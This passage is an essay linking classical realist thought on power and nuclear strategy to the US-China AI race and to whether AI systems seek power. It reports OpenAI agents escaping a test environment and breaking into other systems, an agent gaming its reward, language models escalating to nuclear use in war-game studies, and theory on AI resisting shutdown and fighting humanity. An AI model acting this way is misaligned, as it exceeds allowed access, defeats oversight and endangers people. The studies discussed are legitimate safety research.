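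Niebuhr also thought that refusing to use power could be irresponsible. When Japan invaded Manchuria, his brother Richard argued in 1932 that America should stay out, because a sinful nation had no standing to judge another. Reinhold answered that no nation would ever be completely disinterested, so a country that waited for pure motives would never act. Van Dyke traces this thinking into the Cold War in *‘Serenity’ in an Uncertain Age*. By 1951 Niebuhr wanted America to build up a "preponderance of political, moral and military strength", large enough to deter Moscow from starting a war. Amodei makes a similar case for a democratic lead in AI. An American could accept everything Niebuhr wrote about pride and still conclude that a Chinese lead would be worse.

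People who shared Niebuhr's ideas drew opposite policies from them, as others did with Morgenthau's outlook. Paul Nitze used the language of Christian realism in NSC-68, the 1950 government report that called for a huge military build-up. George Kennan, the diplomat who called Niebuhr "the father of us all", clashed with Nitze over how far to rely on force.

Van Dyke also reports a complaint by two ethicists, David Clough and Brian Stiltner, that Christian realists affirm a moral limit, violate it mournfully when the consequences seem important enough, and then explain why the limit still matters as an ideal. A government could race to superintelligence in this spirit. Humility makes a difference only if it rules something out, and for Niebuhr it ruled out preventive war, meaning an attack on the Soviet Union to end the contest for good. The nearest equivalent today would be for America to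 seek a lead in AI while promising not to use it to cripple China or bring down its government. Amodei's hope of using AI to weaken autocracies from the inside would be hard to reconcile with such a promise.

Carr's defence of the Munich agreement shows the danger of treating suspicion of one's own side as a complete policy. He had good reason to doubt Britain's high-minded account of itself, but this was no help in judging Hitler's demands, which had no limit. In 1947, when former Vice President Henry Wallace wanted a conciliatory line towards Moscow, Niebuhr wrote that "in the Nazi days this was called appeasement". Americans who distrust their own government's motives in AI still have to judge China's motives as well.

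### Old statecraft and new weapons

Morgenthau made a more radical argument about nuclear weapons in *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* (1964). He argued that people had entered a new age but still thought in the terms of the old one. Governments had always been able to use force as a rational means to their ends, because a war might gain them more than they lost. But an all-out nuclear war would destroy whatever a government was fighting for, so it could not be a means to any end.

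Morgenthau thought governments had responded to nuclear weapons by contradicting themselves. They committed themselves to using force while fear of using it paralysed them. They looked for a way to fight a nuclear war without its predictable consequences. They ran an arms race while trying to stop it, and they relied on alliances even though no ally could be trusted to risk annihilation for another. Morgenthau also disagreed with Kissinger about limited nuclear war. Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) had argued that the threat of all-out war was too dangerous to be credible and that limited nuclear war was a usable alternative, but Morgenthau doubted that such a war would stay limited.

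Niebuhr treated the bomb mainly as a terrible new version of an old problem. He cautiously supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he called "the culmination of our own strategy of total war", but agreed with critics who compared the American justification to Nazi morality. In September 1945 he warned the victors against "an orgy of the most nauseous self-righteousness". After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, he accepted in a 1950 church report that a nuclear war in defence of American democracy could be just.

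Morgenthau is therefore more useful to anyone who thinks AI overturns the rules of statecraft. He might have seen the wish to win an AI race as another habit from an earlier age. A country that finished first with a system it could not control would gain nothing it wanted, just as no country could get what it wanted from an all-out nuclear war.

Kissinger spent much of his last years on AI. In a 2018 essay he feared that the achievements of the Enlightenment might "go the way of the Incas", who met a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. His last book on the subject was *Genesis*, written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. According to Coleman's review in *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance*, the three warn that AI in a few hands could create a greater imbalance of power than the modern world has seen. Those hands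 may belong to companies rather than governments, since OpenAI, Google, Baidu and others already have resources that many states lack. This is awkward for a theory about the balance of power between states. Coleman reports that Kissinger envisaged an order based on rules, like the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while Schmidt and Mundie cautioned that such agreements would be hard to carry out because AI moves so fast.

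Ferguson wants an AI arms control agreement soon. He compares America's present lead to its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and fears that China might seize control of Taiwan's chip industry before America can launch a crippling cyberattack. In the first Cold War, the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. Ferguson argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But a Chinese government might fear, as the Soviets did, that an agreement would keep it behind.

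Ferguson calls the nuclear analogy "admittedly imperfect", and some of the differences matter a great deal for arms control. Inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can measure an AI model's abilities. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies are building AI and racing one another as well as China. Ferguson compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*. A president who promised Beijing restraint would have to impose it on these companies, but in June the Trump administration was only asking them to submit powerful models for voluntary review before release.

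AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. In the Iran war, the Pentagon used its targeting system alongside Anthropic's Claude, which businesses use to write software. Nuclear technology was first used as a weapon, and the world still has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working reactors. A treaty that cut the number of warheads would have little effect on civilians, while one that restricted AI models would take away products they use at work.

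Another difference is that nobody has identified a sensible stopping point for the AI race. Morgenthau's case against the nuclear arms race relied on one, since he argued that a country already able to destroy its enemy gains nothing from more warheads. If every improvement in AI brings some further advantage, each side will always have a reason to continue, and the stalemate that steadied the Cold War may never arrive.

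### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The two governments have nevertheless begun to bargain. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government published its own text of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China's State Council to "AI". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the American term.

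The published passages commit the two countries to talking but do not limit what either may build. Stan adds that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

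This was potentially the most important agreement of the autumn, but Bessent described it in a television interview, not in a published text. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work.

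On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". However, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that it contained no arms-control commitments.

The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the race, and said American companies needed to keep their lead.

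This combination is consistent with classical realism, since rivals can bargain wherever their interests overlap. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, made a similar case shortly before the September agreement, without appealing to the realists. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems, he argued that Beijing would want an explanation from Washington if a Chinese company were the next victim, and that Washington would want the same from Beijing. He proposed that experts compare their general methods for testing and monitoring AI while withholding details that could help a rival, and that both countries invest in tools for verifying future promises.

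An incident channel can be useful even to governments that both intend to win, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. A military agreement against letting machines choose targets faster than any officer could review them is harder to keep, because breaking it might win a battle and neither government currently has a reliable way to find out whether the other is doing so.

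## Whether AI systems could have a drive to dominate

When Xi called for AI to remain under human control, he was referring to a danger from the machines rather than from a rival government. People who worry about this danger often say that AI systems might seek power, which sounds like Morgenthau's *animus dominandi*, but most of them write about goals and rewards and do not mention Morgenthau.

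An AI system might want power for its own sake, as Morgenthau thought people do. It might want something else and find power useful for getting it. Or it might have learned, from the human writing it was trained on, to act like an ambitious person.

### Power for its own sake

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that a machine would have no wish to dominate. They say people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in primate history. Intelligence helps an animal pursue its goals but does not supply them. Animals got their instinct to survive from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Zador and LeCun point out that male elephants fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate, while female Asian elephants live in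 cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. The females are presumably about as intelligent as the males, so intelligence does not explain the fighting.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar complaint. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

These statements predate ChatGPT, but the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends the same view in the more recent *What Does AI Want?*. He argues that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation and serve a self that wants to survive, while the "goals" of an AI system are narrow targets that depend on the context. A moth leaves more descendants if its deceptive markings work, but a language model gains nothing when it deceives someone, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive. He concedes that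 natural selection could give AI systems selfish drives if they copied themselves in the wild and competed for millions of generations, a, possibility he and Simon Friederich also discuss in *The Selfish Machine*. He therefore supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

Classical realists have good reason to accept most of Zador and LeCun's argument. On Schütt's reading, Morgenthau traced the desire to dominate to a need for relationships that people cannot satisfy by consent, and Niebuhr traced pride to the fear of death. There is little evidence that an AI system is lonely or afraid of dying. Zador and LeCun expected people to remain in command of the machines, which Morgenthau would have considered dangerous in itself.

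But Boudry also writes that AI systems will "just sit there impassively" unless somebody asks them for something. This describes chatbots better than agents, which companies now leave to work on their own. OpenAI's agents attacked other computer systems while working on a task they had been given, though nobody had asked them to attack anything. They didn't need a drive to dominate to do this, since breaking into a system can be a way to get a job done.

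### Power as a means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computing resources to do it. The machine does this because more computers would help it find a proof, not because it has any interest in ruling anyone.

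Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Proponents of instrumental convergence accept this and ask what a machine would do to achieve those goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues name Zador, LeCun and Pinker among the people who attribute fears of power-seeking AI to anthropomorphism. Their reply, finalized in 2021, is a mathematical theorem about agents that have no human psychology.

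The theorem concerns an agent that moves between a limited number of states, each with a reward. An optimal agent follows the plan that earns the most reward. Turner and colleagues ask which actions would be optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to states, rather than assuming a particular goal.

Suppose an agent can go left, which shuts it down for good, or right, which lets it choose one of three rooms to stay in. Suppose also that the rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero, and that any delay in reaching them doesn't matter. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent that picks the best outcome will therefore avoid shutdown three times in four, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive or gain power.

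The result holds even if the rewards are not drawn at random. For example, the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 falls on shutdown in six of them, so going right is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one action offers a copy of everything another action offers, and more, most rearrangements of the rewards will not favour the action with fewer options.

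They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the formula

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the agent's current state, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there, and *V*\* is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state from which the agent can reach all three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

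This result is not true by definition, because the move that leads to more power is not always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move to greater power is best only one time in three.

Instrumental power-seeking is closer to selfishness, which Morgenthau named as the other root of conflict, than to the *animus dominandi*. It also fits his remark that a state needs power to secure anything else. Someone who wants power as a means should stop seeking it once more of it no longer helps, whereas the *animus dominandi* has no such limit. This difference may disappear if the goal has no limit. A machine told to make as much money as possible, or to be as certain as possible of an answer, might always have a use for more resources. Its pursuit of power would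 then look like Napoleon's, though it came from a badly chosen instruction.

David Thorstad thinks people conclude far too much from instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), he accepts that power would help AI systems reach many goals. Money would help him too, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that nothing else they cared about would hold them back.

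Thorstad argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues does not show that AI systems would have a drive to dominate. The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. Power in their sense is also compatible with any goal, including a selfless wish to help people.

His cleverest objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but never leave. Since Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, the theorem implies that most goals would send the agent there. In the example above, if six harmless dreams replaced shutdown, the harmless choice would be best six times in nine. Either the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would notice that all the dreams are much the same, in which case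 the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become a robber. His upbringing shaped his values, and training may similarly shape an AI system's values. He grants that training goes wrong in small ways. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he argues that language models understand human instructions much better than such simple systems do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

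The best reply is that a model can understand a moral rule without reliably acting on it. OpenAI's agents could probably have explained why it is wrong to break into other people's computers. Thorstad's bank example has the same weakness. His other values restrain him only because he has them, and whether training gives an AI system such values is the point in dispute. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. One sufficiently capable system seeking catastrophic power might be enough to create the danger, though Thorstad's version of the argument requires that a wide range of AI systems seek it.

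Thorstad is right that the theorem cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. It does show that an agent can have reason to resist shutdown without a survival instinct, which is enough to answer Zador and LeCun. How far AI systems would go depends on how well training works, which no theorem about rearranged rewards can establish.

### Habits learned from human writing

Thorstad remarks that most normal people find world domination unappealing. Morgenthau would have disagreed, since he thought that nearly everyone desires it and that society frustrates the desire. If he was right, the books and articles used to train language models are full of that desire. A model could then acquire it from human writing rather than through evolution, which Zador and LeCun's argument would not rule out.

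In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, whether it would order a military intervention. He wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and the defence of a partner, and varied seven facts in each, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths. He ran each of the resulting 640 versions 100 times.

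The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support for the war raised the score by 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 and heavy civilian casualties by only 6. The results varied more across models than Chupilkin's description, "remarkably consistent", suggests. When he tried one scenario on four other models, average scores ran from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a high chance of victory made Claude Sonnet less willing to invade.

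These models are old now, and they answered one question at a time. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another through whole crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

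At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the simulation randomly made some moves more extreme than the player intended. GPT-5.2 was cautious when there was no deadline, and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it abandoned its caution once it would otherwise have faced certain defeat, and won six out of eight games.

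Payne compares GPT-5.2 in the games without a deadline to the liberals Carr criticised, who expected others to return their restraint. The comparison leaves out the more interesting part of Carr's argument, that satisfied powers preach restraint because the existing order suits them. That explanation does not fit GPT-5.2, which stayed restrained while it was losing territory.

Payne's models were playing leaders whose characters he had described to them, in games that one side had to win. Claude's justification for one nuclear threat cited its "role as aggressor" and the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again. So although the models' refusal ever to concede looks a lot like the *animus dominandi*, it may instead reflect a prediction of what such a leader would do, or of what would win the game.

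Changing a model's role can help show whether its behaviour comes from that role or from a drive of its own. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in otherwise identical situations and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, but only 10 per cent when they advised the United States. In some explanations, the models cited the country's actual policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A stable desire for domination should not depend so heavily on which country the model is advising. Even when only the order of the options changed, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions.

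Language can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models advised a country that was already beating a non-nuclear opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, but five of the nine models launched one in most runs whatever the language. Since the strike was unnecessary, this experiment comes closest of any discussed here to showing domination for its own sake. However, the models were told that the country's leadership expected the adviser to "WIN", and a strike removed any remaining doubt about the result. A better test would be to leave out that instruction and see whether the models still attacked.

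Role-playing can still be harmful. If an army gave real weapons to a model that imitated a ruthless leader, the victims would suffer the same harm whether or not the ruthlessness was sincere. The difference matters for prevention, because a new role or instruction may stop an imitation but would not remove a lasting drive.

Behaviour that nobody requested would be better evidence of a model's own motives, though its purpose would still matter. If a model reasoned, unprompted, about how to stop training from changing its goals, that would be evidence that it protects its goals, not that it wants to dominate anyone.

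### War without a will to power

AI systems and people might fight even if no AI system ever has a drive to dominate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses James Fearon's bargaining model of war. War destroys things both sides want, so in this model both should prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their relative strength. The model is used to explain why they sometimes fail to reach one.

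Suppose, for example, that AI systems and humanity dispute resources worth 100, that each side has an even chance of winning a war for all of them, and that the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Each side's expected gain from war is then 40, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

If each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can give 60 to both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war.

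A settlement can also fail when both sides agree about their chances. Suppose the chances are even today, but the AI systems will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. War would then be worth 80 to them, so they could demand at least that much and leave humanity with 20 or less. Humanity would do better by fighting now, which would get it 40. The AI systems might promise not to use their future strength, but nobody could enforce the promise. China would have a similar reason to attack an American superintelligence project before it was finished.

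Goldstein adds that human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by sparing each other's cities or civilians. AI systems may have neither, so humans and AI systems would find it harder to agree on limits.

Goldstein places his analysis in the "realist" tradition, by which he means structural explanations of war, not Morgenthau's kind. But he assumes that the two sides have conflicting goals, partly because of instrumental convergence. Thorstad's criticism therefore applies to him too, though less strongly, because two sides can fight over resources without either wanting to disempower the other permanently. Goldstein also notes that people do not bargain with the ants they step on, so his model applies only while the two sides are roughly comparable in power.

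The comparison between AI and states therefore works better with Waltz's realism than with Morgenthau's. People and machines that cannot trust each other could end up at war whatever either is like. To reduce that risk, Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and perhaps territory or political rights for AI systems. Giving territory to an opponent may bring peace if it fights out of fear or mistrust, but if it has a limitless desire to dominate, the concession would repeat the mistake of Munich, which Carr defended.
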